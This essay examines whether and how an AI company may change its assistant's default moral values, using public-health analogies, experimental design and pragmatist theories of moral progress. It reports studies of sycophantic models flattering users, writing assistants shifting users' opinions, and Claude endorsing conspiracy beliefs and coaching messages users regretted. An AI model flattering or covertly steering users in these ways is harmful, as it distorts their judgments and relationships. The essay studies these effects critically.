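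The line between bodies and minds is less clear than this suggests. Health campaigns have deliberately changed how people feel about smoking around children, and most of us are glad they did. But an antismoking poster presents its argument openly, so a smoker can read it and disagree. When an assistant becomes slightly more approving of everyone's plans, users see no stated view about approval that they could dispute. If the company published the new default and argued for it, the change would be much more like the poster and would come closer to meeting the condition of public justification.

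### Schools

A company could reply that schools shape values too, and do so with public authority. Children have to attend, their teachers aren't neutral about racism or cheating, and nobody asks each child for consent.

This reply works against anyone who thinks moral influence is never acceptable, but it supports a company's case less than the company might hope. Parents can vote for the people who set the syllabus. Pupils have a dozen teachers who disagree with each other, and in many countries their parents can send them elsewhere. Even with this mandate, schools can't do whatever they like. In 1943 the US Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not force children to salute the flag, although an elected legislature had wanted schools to promote patriotism. If a state may not require a ten-year-old to profess a belief, a company with no mandate needs a very good reason to adjust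 the beliefs of adults without telling them.

A company could gain some of the school's legitimacy by sticking to values that nearly everyone shares, such as telling the truth. That would justify making an assistant less flattering, but not making it take sides on whether adult children owe their parents a weekly phone call.

### The model as it already is

The other reply is that the old default affects everyone too. This reply is stronger for an AI company than for a town that votes against fluoride, because the company trained its old default, while nobody put the natural fluoride in the lake. The five conditions therefore apply to both versions, and the new one must still be checked against them even though the old one was not.

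Water authorities also remove contaminants, and this is the public health practice that best supports changing an AI system's values without users' consent. Nobody expects a town to hold a referendum before it removes lead. The harm is well established, hardly anyone wants lead for its own sake, and waiting for a trial would leave people drinking it. The same reasoning applies when a company stops its assistant from encouraging self-harm.

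Companies could describe almost any change as removing a harm. A man whose daughter has cut him off may think that advice to leave one's family is harmful, while a woman who escaped a violent father may think it saved her life. If both would agree that an answer was dangerous, the company has a good case for removing it everywhere without asking. If they wouldn't agree, the company is choosing between their values, and the precedent of clean water is no guide to which it should choose.

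## Measuring what a change in a model's values does to a population

For about six years, Muskegon's children gave dentists a rough idea of what would have happened to teeth in Grand Rapids without fluoride. A company that gives everyone a new default at once has no Muskegon. Suppose it switches all its users to the apologizing version on December 1, and surveys find that people apologized first in 20 out of 100 quarrels in November and 33 in December. The effect of the change is the difference between that 33 and what the December figure would have been on the old version. Nobody used the old version in December, so the company has to guess. (Whether more apologies are a good thing is a separate question.)

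### Before-and-after comparisons

People may make up more readily over Christmas, so the easiest guess, that December would have been like November without the new version, may be wrong. The new version caused ten extra apologies per 100 quarrels if Christmas alone would have raised the figure to 23, but it reduced apologies if Christmas alone would have raised the figure to 35. The company may also have gained millions of users in December who were more polite to begin with, or changed several other things in the same update.

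Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). By the end, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also spent less time with other people. Every group used a chatbot, so the researchers warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. They could still compare the versions they had assigned at random. People who talked to ChatGPT by voice ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely on a four-point scale than those who typed.

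Repeated use of an assistant can also change people, whatever the assistant's values are. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Some used a model with access to their earlier conversations or a summary of their survey answers, while others used one with no information about them. How useful people found the AI and how close they felt to it changed over the five days, more because of repeated use than because of personalization. If Google DeepMind had given everyone the personalized model and compared the last day with the first, it might have attributed the whole change to personalization.

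A rival assistant's users can serve as a makeshift control group. If their apologies rose from 22 to 25 over the same two months, the company could subtract that rise of 3 from its own rise of 13 and attribute the remaining 10 to the new version. This works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the new version. The rival may have updated its own model in December, which could distort the comparison.

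### How interference spoils an A/B test

An A/B test avoids these problems because both groups live through the same December. But it assumes that each person responds only to her own version, which *Graph cluster randomization* (2013) calls the "stable unit treatment value assumption". This is reasonable when a search engine tests a new color scheme, since the colors one person sees hardly affect how long another spends searching, but it is much less reasonable for advice about quarrels.

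Suppose every user has a partner who also uses the assistant. On the old version, each person apologizes first in 20 out of 100 quarrels. Getting the new version adds 6 first apologies per 100 quarrels. Having a partner on the new version adds another 4, because people who have recently received an apology are more willing to offer the next one. If the company randomly assigns half its users to the new version, half the people in each group will have a partner on it, which adds 2 to each group's average.

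| Apologies per 100 quarrels | Nobody has the new version | Half of users have it | Everyone has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users on the old version | 20 | 22 | – |
| Users on the new version | – | 28 | 30 |

The A/B test compares 28 with 22 and shows an effect of 6, although releasing the new version to everyone would add 10. The test could also overstate the effect. If people relax when their partner starts apologizing, and offer 4 fewer apologies themselves, the test will compare 24 with 18 and again show an effect of 6, but a universal release would add only 2.

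A bigger test wouldn't help, because in this example the groups differ by 6 no matter what share of users gets the new version. The same thing happens on social networks. *The power of A/B testing under interference* (2017) uses the example of Twitter, where a user who becomes more active affects the people connected to her, including those in the other group.

### Designs that reduce interference

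The company could assign couples instead of individuals, so that both partners have the same version and the test correctly compares 30 with 20. But the company may not know who is married to whom, and people also quarrel with their mothers and repeat advice to their friends. The company could instead randomize whole clusters, as in a trial of fluoride. These clusters could be towns or tightly connected parts of a social network.

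Fatemi and Zheleva (2020) show in *Minimizing Interference and Selection Bias in Network Experiment Design* that randomizing clusters can produce two groups made up of different kinds of people. If a company randomizes ten towns, both university towns might get the new version, and their students may quarrel differently from everyone else. One remedy is to pair similar towns and randomly choose one from each pair to get the new version.

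A company can also measure the interference. *A Method for Measuring Network Effects of One-to-One Communication Features* (2019) describes designs that still randomize individuals but treat different proportions of them. Suppose 10 percent of users get the new version in some towns and 90 percent in others. In the example where apologies encourage apologies, people on the old version would apologize in 20.4 of every 100 quarrels in the first set of towns and 23.6 in the second. These people have the same assistant in both sets of towns, so the difference must come from other people's assistants.

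Some companies switch everyone back and forth between two versions, perhaps week by week. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) notes that this works less well when interactions span more than one period. Switching is a poor way to test moral advice, because a woman who learned last week that she should apologize first will still remember that when the old version returns.

A staged release can provide a good comparison if the company chooses the order at random. Suppose it divides its users into 12 regions and switches one region to the new version each month, starting in January. At the end of June, six regions have the new version and six still have the old one. Because the regions switch in different months, Christmas can't be the reason if apologies rise in each region soon after its switch. But the comparison ends in December, when the last region switches, so this schedule can't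 reveal a harm that takes two years to appear.

To look for slower effects, the company could keep perhaps one user in 1,000 on the old version and compare them with everyone else after a year or two. It would have to end the comparison if the old version turned out to be dangerous. It should also count everyone originally in either group, including people who have stopped using the assistant. If a blunt version drives away the users who most want praise, those who remain will look more tolerant of criticism, even though none of them has changed.

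Interference returns if the group kept on the old version is scattered across the population. Nearly all of its members' partners would have the new version, so in the example members would apologize in 24 quarrels and other users in 30. The comparison would again show a difference of 6 and miss the 4 extra apologies that had already spread to the group. Keeping whole towns on the old version would give a more accurate estimate.

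### Experiments on immediate responses

Most of the published evidence comes from smaller trials, in which researchers recruit people to talk to a model that has been given particular instructions. Many of these trials measure people's responses only immediately after the conversation.

In the best-known study, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on flattery with 2,405 Americans. In one, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives to a model that either endorsed what they had done or disapproved of it. Those who talked to the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict.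 Half of those whose actions the model had endorsed apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those whose actions it had disapproved of.

These are large differences, but they don't show how much flattery changed people, because the comparison model influenced them in the opposite direction. Cheng and colleagues say they had no neutral version, partly because people tended to read neutral answers as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a flattering model with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a conflict made them no more likely to blame the other person and no less likely to consider that person's point of view. The two teams measured slightly different things, but the comparison model's disapproval may account for a good part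 of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

Knowing that advice comes from an AI doesn't seem to reduce its influence. In another of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted the same reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. What people say about AI advice in advance is an even poorer guide to how they will respond to it. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) found that 72.6 percent of people preferred a human's ethical advice before they had seen any. Among people who read a human's advice and an AI's, both labeled, only 53.2 percent preferred the human's.

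An assistant can also influence people who never ask for its opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI whose suggestions favored one side, and their opinions moved toward that side. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Both teams asked for people's opinions soon after the writing task, so neither study shows that the new opinions lasted.

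Small studies of moral dilemmas have found similar effects. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that ChatGPT's advice affected whether people would sacrifice one life to save five, even when it gave no argument. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32 percent of participants reversed their judgment of one such dilemma after reading an AI's counterargument, and 37 percent did so for another. The study didn't include counterarguments from people, so its results don't establish whether the AI was more persuasive than a person would have been.

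### Experiments that followed people for weeks

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) comes closest to testing a value change. Lyu, Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o either rule-based principles, under which some acts are wrong whatever good they do, or utilitarian principles, which favor whatever produces the most well-being. Each of 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with one version and then judged whether a harmful act was acceptable. The act would do more good overall in only ten of the dilemmas.

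Comparing the two kinds of dilemma gives each person two scores. Suppose a woman rejects the harm in nine of the ten cases where it does little good, but in five of the ten where it does more good. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Her rule-based score is 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83, which estimates how often she rejects harm when she isn't deciding by the outcome.

Right after the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based version scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on rule-based morality than the other group, and those who had talked to the utilitarian version scored 0.98 higher on the utilitarian measure. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. These are very large effects for an afternoon's conversation. But participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and may have remembered the arguments. Each group also had only about 60 people, so the results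 would fit a true effect half as large.

Lyu and colleagues then gave 274 Americans one of the two versions or no AI. The rule-based version made people more rule-based, which predicted less support for policies the model had never discussed, such as compulsory vaccination and legal abortion. That could matter a great deal, but the researchers inferred it by linking the version to people's moral leanings and those leanings to their policy views, which is weaker evidence than a simple difference in support between the groups. In the small Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot changed how immoral people thought an act was but had only an inconsistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish it, so changing someone's moral judgment doesn't always change what they want done.

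There is less evidence about what people actually do. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of the first group said they had followed GPT-4o's advice. So did 59.5 percent of the hobby group, which suggests that people readily say yes to this question. The trial also can't show how many would have done the same without the advice. Still, more than 60 percent reported following even high-stakes advice, so a change in what an assistant recommends could affect many decisions. Talking about problems made no lasting difference to people's well-being compared with talking about hobbies.

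Two longer trials measured how effects develop with continued use of an AI. In Ibrahim and colleagues' main trial, 1,364 Americans spent three weeks using a flattering, neutral or challenging model, or no model. People with the flattering model became less satisfied with their real social lives than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The researchers found no effect on how much time people spent with others or on how open they were to being wrong. Most of the measurements were taken while people were still using the models, so they don't show whether the dissatisfaction would fade afterwards.

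*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a warmer or colder model every weekday for four weeks. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first conversation, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. However, people with the warm versions were sadder when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. A company that tested the warm model for a day would have overestimated its appeal and missed most of the attachment.

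### When the average stays the same

All these trials compare averages, but a new default can also make people more alike. Suppose half of users apologize in 10 quarrels out of 100 and the other half in 30, and a new version brings everyone to 20. The average is still 20, so a company that looked only at averages would conclude that nothing had happened.

AI seems to make people's writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies, including one in which people who got ideas from a model wrote better stories that were also more similar to one another. In another, people working with a model converged as a group, even though each felt more productive. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomized trials in which AI made people's writing more uniform and influenced the views they expressed. People who write alike may still judge differently,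 since they may keep opinions they no longer write down. But a company could easily check whether judgments converge too by comparing the spread of the two groups' answers as well as their averages.

### How many people a test needs

A company's real value changes will usually be subtler than the differences in these trials, and detecting small effects takes very large groups. Suppose researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. If d is the effect in standard deviations, they need roughly

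15.7 ÷ d² people in each group.

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of people. The table applies this to four effects that researchers have found.

| Effect | Size (d) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian leaning two weeks later (Lyu and colleagues) | 0.73 | 30 |
| Lower satisfaction with social life (Ibrahim and colleagues) | 0.20 | 390 |
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion on economic policy | 0.034 | 13,600 |
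| Emotional words in Facebook's 2012 experiment | 0.02 | 39,000 |

Akbulut and colleagues planned for 380 people per group, enough to detect effects of 0.30 or more. That was sensible for their purpose, but a trial of that size would almost certainly miss an effect of 0.02. When such a trial finds "no significant effect", the effect may still be big enough to matter across a whole population.

Suppose willingness to cut off a difficult relative follows a bell curve, and an assistant with 500 million users raises every user's willingness by 0.02 standard deviations. Before the change, about 11.4 million users are more than two standard deviations above the average. After it, about 550,000 more users are above that same threshold, and about 530,000 fewer are more than two standard deviations below the original average.

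The change is smaller than it sounds, because nearly all of those 550,000 people were already just below the line and each moved only a fiftieth of a standard deviation. Crossing the line matters if people act differently beyond it, for example if a daughter decides not to call her father back. The figure is also based on everyone moving by the same amount. If one user in 50 moved by a whole standard deviation and nobody else moved, the average would rise by the same 0.02, but about 1.4 million more people would be beyond the line. Companies should therefore look at who changed most as well as the average.

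Randomizing by town makes the numbers much larger, because people in the same town resemble each other and each extra person adds less information. The company has to multiply its sample by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of people it surveys in each town and ρ is the share of the variation in their answers that comes from differences between towns. If ρ is just 1 percent and the company surveys 100 people per town, it needs about 78,000 people in 780 towns on each side to detect an effect of 0.02. Surveying more people in each town reduces the number of towns, but never below about 390.

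Surveying people before the change as well as after it allows a much smaller sample. If people's first answers predict three-quarters of the variation in their later ones, an ordinary A/B test needs only about a quarter as many people, or roughly 10,000 per group.

### What companies can measure and what outsiders can see

Only the company can assign hundreds of thousands of ordinary users to two versions of a model and follow them for a year. It knows which version each person had on which day, and it can see who stopped using it. It might also notice from their conversations that people on one version keep coming back with the same quarrel. But users don't tell the assistant most of what happens in their marriages, so even the company would have to ask them about it.

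Outside researchers can test the models without anyone's help. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that their tendency to seek relationships had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Regular tests like these could catch an unannounced change in a default, but they don't measure its effect on people.

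Outsiders can study how a value change affects people by creating one themselves. Kirk and colleagues used a Llama model, whose weights anyone can download, and adjusted its internal activity to make it warmer or colder by set amounts. This gave them much finer control than written instructions would have. But paid participants who talk to an unfamiliar model for ten minutes a day may not behave like people who confide in their usual assistant.

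Size is the other obstacle. Akbulut and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $4 bonus, or about $47 each for the five sessions. At that rate, even a five-day experiment with 39,000 people in each of two groups would cost about $3.7 million in pay. A company already has users who talk to its assistant without being paid.

Some of the best evidence therefore depends on AI companies' cooperation. MIT's researchers were able to test modified versions of ChatGPT because OpenAI took part in their trial. A company could go further by letting outside researchers recruit volunteers from among its users. It would randomly assign each volunteer a version of the model, and reveal the assignments only after the researchers had collected the volunteers' answers. The researchers wouldn't need to read any conversations, and the company couldn't quietly drop a result it disliked.

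Even this would cover only people who use the assistant. If the company released new defaults region by region in random order and published the dates, anyone with a survey could compare the regions. Researchers could ask parents how often they speak to their grown-up children, whether or not either of them has ever used the assistant. The results would then include people affected by someone else's use of it, such as a father whose daughter stopped calling.

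## What would make a measured change a moral improvement

Suppose an AI company runs a good trial comparing two versions of its assistant. The old version tends to support users who plan to cut off a relative. The new one questions the plan by asking what happened, what the user has already tried and what she would miss. A year later, 40 percent of people who raised such a plan with the old version have stopped speaking to the relative, compared with 30 percent of those who raised it with the new one. A father whose daughter has started calling him again will think the new version is better, while a woman who wishes she had left her family sooner will think it is worse. Both accept the figures, so more data of the same kind won't settle their disagreement.

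### The objection from competing standards

Rydenfelt (2023), in *Pragmatism and Experimental Bioethics*, calls this the standard objection to experimental ethics. The bioethicist John Arras had argued that on Dewey's view, moral claims only predict what will happen if people live by certain values. If one town prizes family loyalty and another prizes independence, the first may get closer families and the second more independent people, as predicted. Each town will then judge the results by its own values. Arras concluded that in ethics "it is unclear what would count as a successful or fruitful result".

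Some of Dewey's defenders have answered that a surgeon can check whether an operation worked by seeing how well the patient recovers. Rydenfelt points out that this assumes recovery is the goal. His own example is puberty blockers, which predictably stop secondary sex characteristics from developing. Observing this effect doesn't show whether doctors should prescribe them.

Dewey argued that people also learn what their goals are worth by pursuing them. A woman who cuts off her sister because she wants peace may get it, find it lonely and decide that it wasn't worth losing her sister.

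Rydenfelt asks what she has observed in such a case, since nobody can directly see that an outcome is undesirable. He takes his answer from Charles Peirce, the founder of pragmatism, who thought that feelings are responses to things and may fit them well or badly. Her loneliness can lead her to a moral judgment, which may be right or wrong. Feelings can therefore be fallible evidence about whether an end was worth pursuing.

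One difficulty is that feelings often come from moral views people already hold. A woman whose parents taught her never to complain may feel guilty whatever her sister did. Rydenfelt accepts this but replies that culture also affects ordinary observation, and the physical sciences have still reached objective conclusions. He wants investigators to consider each feeling together with what else they know, such as whether the person was drunk, how close she is to the people involved, and which feelings her community has taught her to hide.

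This answers only part of Arras's objection. Consequences can change people's minds about their ends, but the father and the woman who wishes she had left could each live through another year and become surer of their views. Rydenfelt admits that judgments based on emotion are still imprecise. Pragmatists need a way to tell when a revised standard is better than the old one, and they have proposed at least three.

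### Dewey: the change solves the problem

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dewey held that a value judgment succeeds if acting on it solves the problem that prompted it better than the alternatives people have tried or imagined, with acceptable side effects. Fuerstein (2025), in *Moral Progress as Liberal Hegemony*, says that Deweyan progress increases "deep satisfaction", meaning contentment that people still feel when they are well informed, have thought carefully and sympathize with others.

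His example is women's rights in the twentieth century. Cities and new kinds of work gave more women a chance to live independently, which made their traditional roles more frustrating. Women's movements helped them explain what was wrong and argue that they deserved better. Institutions and men's behavior then changed, which relieved some of the frustration. People who had thought about these changes endorsed them.

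The main objection is that people disagree about what counts as a problem. Someone who sees immigration as a problem will see a closed border as a solution. Fuerstein replies on Dewey's behalf that extreme ethnic nationalism couldn't survive accurate information and real sympathy with the people it would hurt. But he concedes that this reply depends on liberal values such as equality and freedom, and suspects that any theory that yields clear conclusions about women's rights must depend on them too. This is awkward for a company with users in nearly every country, some of whom reject those values.

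The company can still check whether its change meets the criterion. If it made the change because users kept regretting their estrangements, it should find out whether fewer of them now do. If it was responding to politicians who complained about broken families, the change might satisfy the politicians without helping the users.

### Kitcher: the people affected would endorse it

The philosopher Philip Kitcher, who also draws on Dewey, judges a change by whether people would accept it after an ideal conversation. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023) lists his conditions for that conversation: everyone whom the change might affect takes part, has the best available information, and treats the others sympathetically and as equals. A change is progressive if people would keep endorsing it through an indefinite series of such conversations.

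Kitcher's historical examples are the abolition of slavery, wider opportunities for women, and the acceptance of same-sex relationships. A discussion of homosexuality that excluded gay people would have failed his first condition, even if it was polite and well informed.

Critics object that the people who won these changes mostly had to fight for them. Kellogg (2022), in a review of Kitcher's *Moral Progress*, gives the example of Virginia Minor, who tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872. She took her case to the Supreme Court, where nine men ruled against her. Nobody had invited the suffragists to a sympathetic conversation, which Kitcher regards as an error that a better method could have corrected. His reply is reasonable if he is explaining why votes for women were an improvement, since that doesn't depend on how women won the vote.

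The criterion is harder to apply to a new change, because nobody can hold the ideal conversation and someone has to guess how it would end. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, asks who should take part, what role experts should have, and how a conversation can include everyone if it also requires participants to be virtuous. A father and the daughter who has cut him off may be the people least able to discuss their quarrel with sympathy for each other.

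Kitcher also cares about how people obtain the evidence. In Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, the philosopher Julia Hermann says she suggested to him that technology could help with social experiments in ethics, and that he liked the idea provided all participants gave informed consent.

### Anderson: the change corrects a bias

In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) argues that we can recognize moral progress without assuming that our present views are right, by looking at how a change came about. If people changed their minds through a process that reduces bias, we have some reason to trust the result.

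Anderson's main case is slavery. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), she says powerful people tend to make moral rules that favor themselves, and then assume that everyone finds the rules acceptable. Even the French philosopher Condorcet, who opposed slavery and thought women should have equal rights immediately, wanted to free enslaved people so gradually that most of those born into slavery in his day would have remained enslaved for decades.

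American slaveholders claimed that the people they enslaved were better off than Northern workers. In *Moral bias and corrective practices*, Anderson (2015) replies that enslaved people kept escaping to the North, while free workers did not go south and ask to be enslaved. Anderson also argues that appeals to the Golden Rule did little to change slaveholders' minds, and that correcting their bias took organized resistance.

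Freed people also influenced what replaced slavery. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States experimented with new systems of work after abolition. In each country, freed people fought over the terms and ended up with more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

We can sometimes identify a bias without already knowing what an unbiased view would be, although Fuerstein criticizes a similar theory by the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi on the grounds that we can't. Condorcet's different treatment of women and enslaved people was suspicious whichever timetable was right, and a blinded drug trial can prevent wishful thinking before anyone knows whether the drug works.

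A more serious limitation is that Anderson's criterion works best for people who can protest. Infants and animals can't, and neither can a father who doesn't know that an assistant's default has changed. A company that took her criterion seriously would have to look for the people its change had hurt.

### When the assistant has changed the judges

All three criteria depend on people's judgments about how things turned out. If an assistant has spent a year telling users that families should stay together, those users' approval of staying together is weak evidence that the assistant was right.

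A small calculation shows how weak it could be. Imagine that 80 percent of users would approve of the new version if it had really helped people, and 75 percent would approve even if it hadn't, because it had persuaded them. You start out thinking that the two possibilities are equally likely, and then you learn that one randomly chosen user approves. The chance that the version helped rises only to

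80 ÷ (80 + 75), or about 52 percent.

Suppose that among people who had never used the system, 70 percent would approve if it had helped and 30 percent would approve if it hadn't. One approval from this group would raise the chance that it had helped from 50 percent to 70 percent. Polling a million users wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows in advance how many of them would approve of a harmful version.

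The company can check its trial for signs that using a version shaped people's approval of it. If most people who used the old version now think you should trust an urge to end contact with someone, and most who used the new version think you should wait before acting on it, each group's approval may show little more than which version it used.

A change in someone's standards can also be an improvement, and good teachers change their pupils' standards all the time. Dewey's model was the connoisseur, who has tried many things and can explain what she likes about them. So the company should ask whether users can give reasons for their new view and have considered the alternative. It could also tell them that the assistant had been questioning plans like theirs by default, and see whether they still hold the new view.

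*Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* discusses the related case of people who accept a restricted life because their society has taught them to. This doesn't prove their belief false, because they might have reached the same belief freely. But nobody will complain about a restriction that everyone accepts, so Kitcher wants societies to review such restrictions periodically even without complaints. According to the paper, he probably can't justify this using only the idea of a good conversation, since people who see no problem have nothing to discuss. An assistant that had changed everyone's values could also leave nobody with a complaint.

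Regret may be missing for the same reason. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In some, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to "block them". In about 50 cases, users sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In about 50 others, users adopted distorted beliefs that Claude had endorsed, such as conspiracy theories. Many of these users seem to have acted on the beliefs, for example by ending relationships, and most still held them. Users could notice the mistake more easily when Claude had chosen their words than when it had changed their beliefs.

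The researchers, two of whom work at Anthropic, could look only at single conversations, so they would have missed regret that came months later. Severe problems were also rare, and even the most common kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

### Five kinds of evidence about cutting off a relative

Suppose each group in the trial consisted of 10,000 people who had told the assistant they planned to cut off a relative. After a year, 4,000 people using the old version had done so, compared with 3,000 using the new one. The company could then consult five kinds of evidence.

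User ratings would probably fall, because people like an assistant that agrees with them. Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated a flattering model's answers about 9 percent higher in quality than those of a model that didn't flatter. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave potentially harmful conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. So a modest drop in ratings is weak evidence of whether the new version is better. The complaints behind the ratings could be much more useful. If a woman writes, "I said he hit me and it asked for his side of the story," the company has found something that an average rating would not have shown.

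Later regret is better evidence, because by then people have lived with their decisions. But the company must also ask people who stayed in touch. The table shows the percentage of people in each position who regret their decision.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off the relative and regret it | 20% of 4,000 = 800 | 10% of 3,000 = 300 |
| Stayed in touch and regret it | 10% of 6,000 = 600 | 15% of 7,000 = 1,050 |
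| Total | 1,400 | 1,350 |

If the company surveyed only people who had cut someone off, it would see regrets fall from 800 to 300 and call the change a success. But the total across everyone hardly changes, and many of the regrets now belong to people who stayed in contact. Regrets also differ in severity. Someone who regrets a dull Christmas with her brother has lost less than someone who regrets another year with a violent father.

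Relatives may never have used the assistant, so it is less likely to have shaped their standards. They can also describe effects the company would otherwise miss, such as a grandmother seeing her grandchildren again. But relatives have their own interests. A controlling father will be delighted that his daughter came back, whether or not she is better off. A sibling who gets on with both of them might be a better witness.

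The company could borrow Anderson's method of watching which way people go when they can choose, although family estrangement is nothing like slavery. If many of the users who stayed in touch with their families leave as soon as they can afford their own rent, their earlier decision to stay looks less like reconciliation.

The company could also show people who had never used either version anonymous accounts of what happened to users, without revealing which version each user had, and ask who seemed to have ended up better off. The new assistant can't have persuaded these judges, but they may have other prejudices. A panel of prosperous Europeans in 1750 could have approved of slavery. Cheng and colleagues compared AI advice with answers from Reddit users and advice columnists, and they acknowledge that those human answers probably reflect American norms.

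Agreement across moral traditions would be some evidence that a change is an improvement. Suppose a Catholic priest, a Confucian scholar and a feminist lawyer who represents abused women all read accounts of how the new version handled particular cases. If they agree that it did well when two brothers had quarreled over a parking space, their agreement counts for more because they would disagree about much else. If they disagree about the case of a daughter who left a strict but loving home, the company has learned that its default takes a side. Agreement isn't proof, since many traditions accepted the subordination of women for centuries.

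Dewey gives a reason for using several kinds of evidence. He thought moral evidence came from what individuals want on reflection, what other people demand of them, and what observers approve or condemn. Later regret, relatives' reports and outside judges' assessments roughly match these sources. Dewey held that none of them automatically overrides the others, so the company can't settle the question just by adding up the results.

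### Results that would count against the new version

A company that likes its new default can explain away almost any result. If ratings fall, it can say that users can't take honesty. If people who stayed in touch are unhappy, it can say that they will be grateful later. Either explanation could be true, but a company that accepts such explanations whenever it needs them will learn nothing from the trial. It should say beforehand what would change its mind. For this trial, it might commit to the following.

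| Result after a year | What the company will do |
|---|---|
| Users who had described violence stay in contact more often than on the old version | Withdraw the new version, whatever else improved |
| Clearly more people regret their decision, counting those who stayed in touch | Withdraw it |
| Most of the extra people who stayed in touch then leave, and say the delay hurt them | Stop counting the drop in estrangements as a benefit |
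| Outside judges think the old version's users ended up better off | Delay a wider release and find out why |
| Ratings fall, but only because people find the assistant less pleasant | Continue |

If the first result appears before the year is over, the company should act on it then. It doesn't need an experiment to learn that beaten people shouldn't go back to their attackers. Rydenfelt notes that past experience has tested many moral views and that people can test others in imagination. He thinks inquiry should begin with genuine doubt, and here the doubt is about ordinary quarrels.

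A bad result doesn't necessarily show which assumption was wrong. If most of the regret comes from people in violent homes, the model may be failing to recognize violence, and questioning other people's plans might still be a good idea. Dewey thought a failed solution could show that people had misunderstood the problem, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor who reconsiders the diagnosis after a treatment fails. The company may repair the model and try again, but it has to treat the repaired version as a new proposal that could also fail. Otherwise it could keep blaming details and never question its view that families should usually stay together.

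The invented trial is inconclusive by these rules. Only 50 fewer people out of 10,000 had regrets, and the company would still need to know how serious the regrets were and what the outside judges thought. It could reasonably conclude that the new version was better for people in minor quarrels, but it wouldn't know whether the new version was better for anyone else.

### Whether evidence can ever show moral progress

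A skeptic could accept all this and still say that evidence can show harm but never moral progress. Nearly everyone counts a broken arm as a harm, so we can discover that a new default led to more broken arms without settling any deep moral question. To call the new default progress, we also have to say which way of living is better overall, and the father and the woman who wishes she had left still disagree about that. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* makes a similar point against Kitcher. However well a practice solves the problem of getting along, it always makes sense to ask whether getting along is all we should care about.

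The skeptic is right that these methods can't certify a change as a moral improvement, and Anderson doesn't promise that they can. She says that methods that correct bias should give us more confidence in our conclusions, but that this "doesn’t mean that they're necessarily true". Kitcher's test can never be complete either, because it depends on whether people would keep endorsing a change indefinitely. Drug trials don't deliver certainty, but we still prefer a drug that has passed them.

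The skeptic's distinction between harm and progress is also weaker than it seems. If evidence can show that one default led to more beatings, it can show that another led to fewer, which is an improvement in at least one respect. And calling something a harm can itself require a disputed value judgment. An estrangement may be a loss to a father and a relief to his daughter, so anyone who calls it a harm is already weighing their claims against each other.

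The skeptic's case is strongest against the overall verdict that a new version is morally better. If a company showed that its new version led to fewer regrets and no more violence, and that people from several traditions preferred the results, it could fairly call the version better in those respects. It would have much less basis for saying that its assistant now understood what children owe their parents, especially if most of the people who agreed with the assistant's view had learned it from the assistant.
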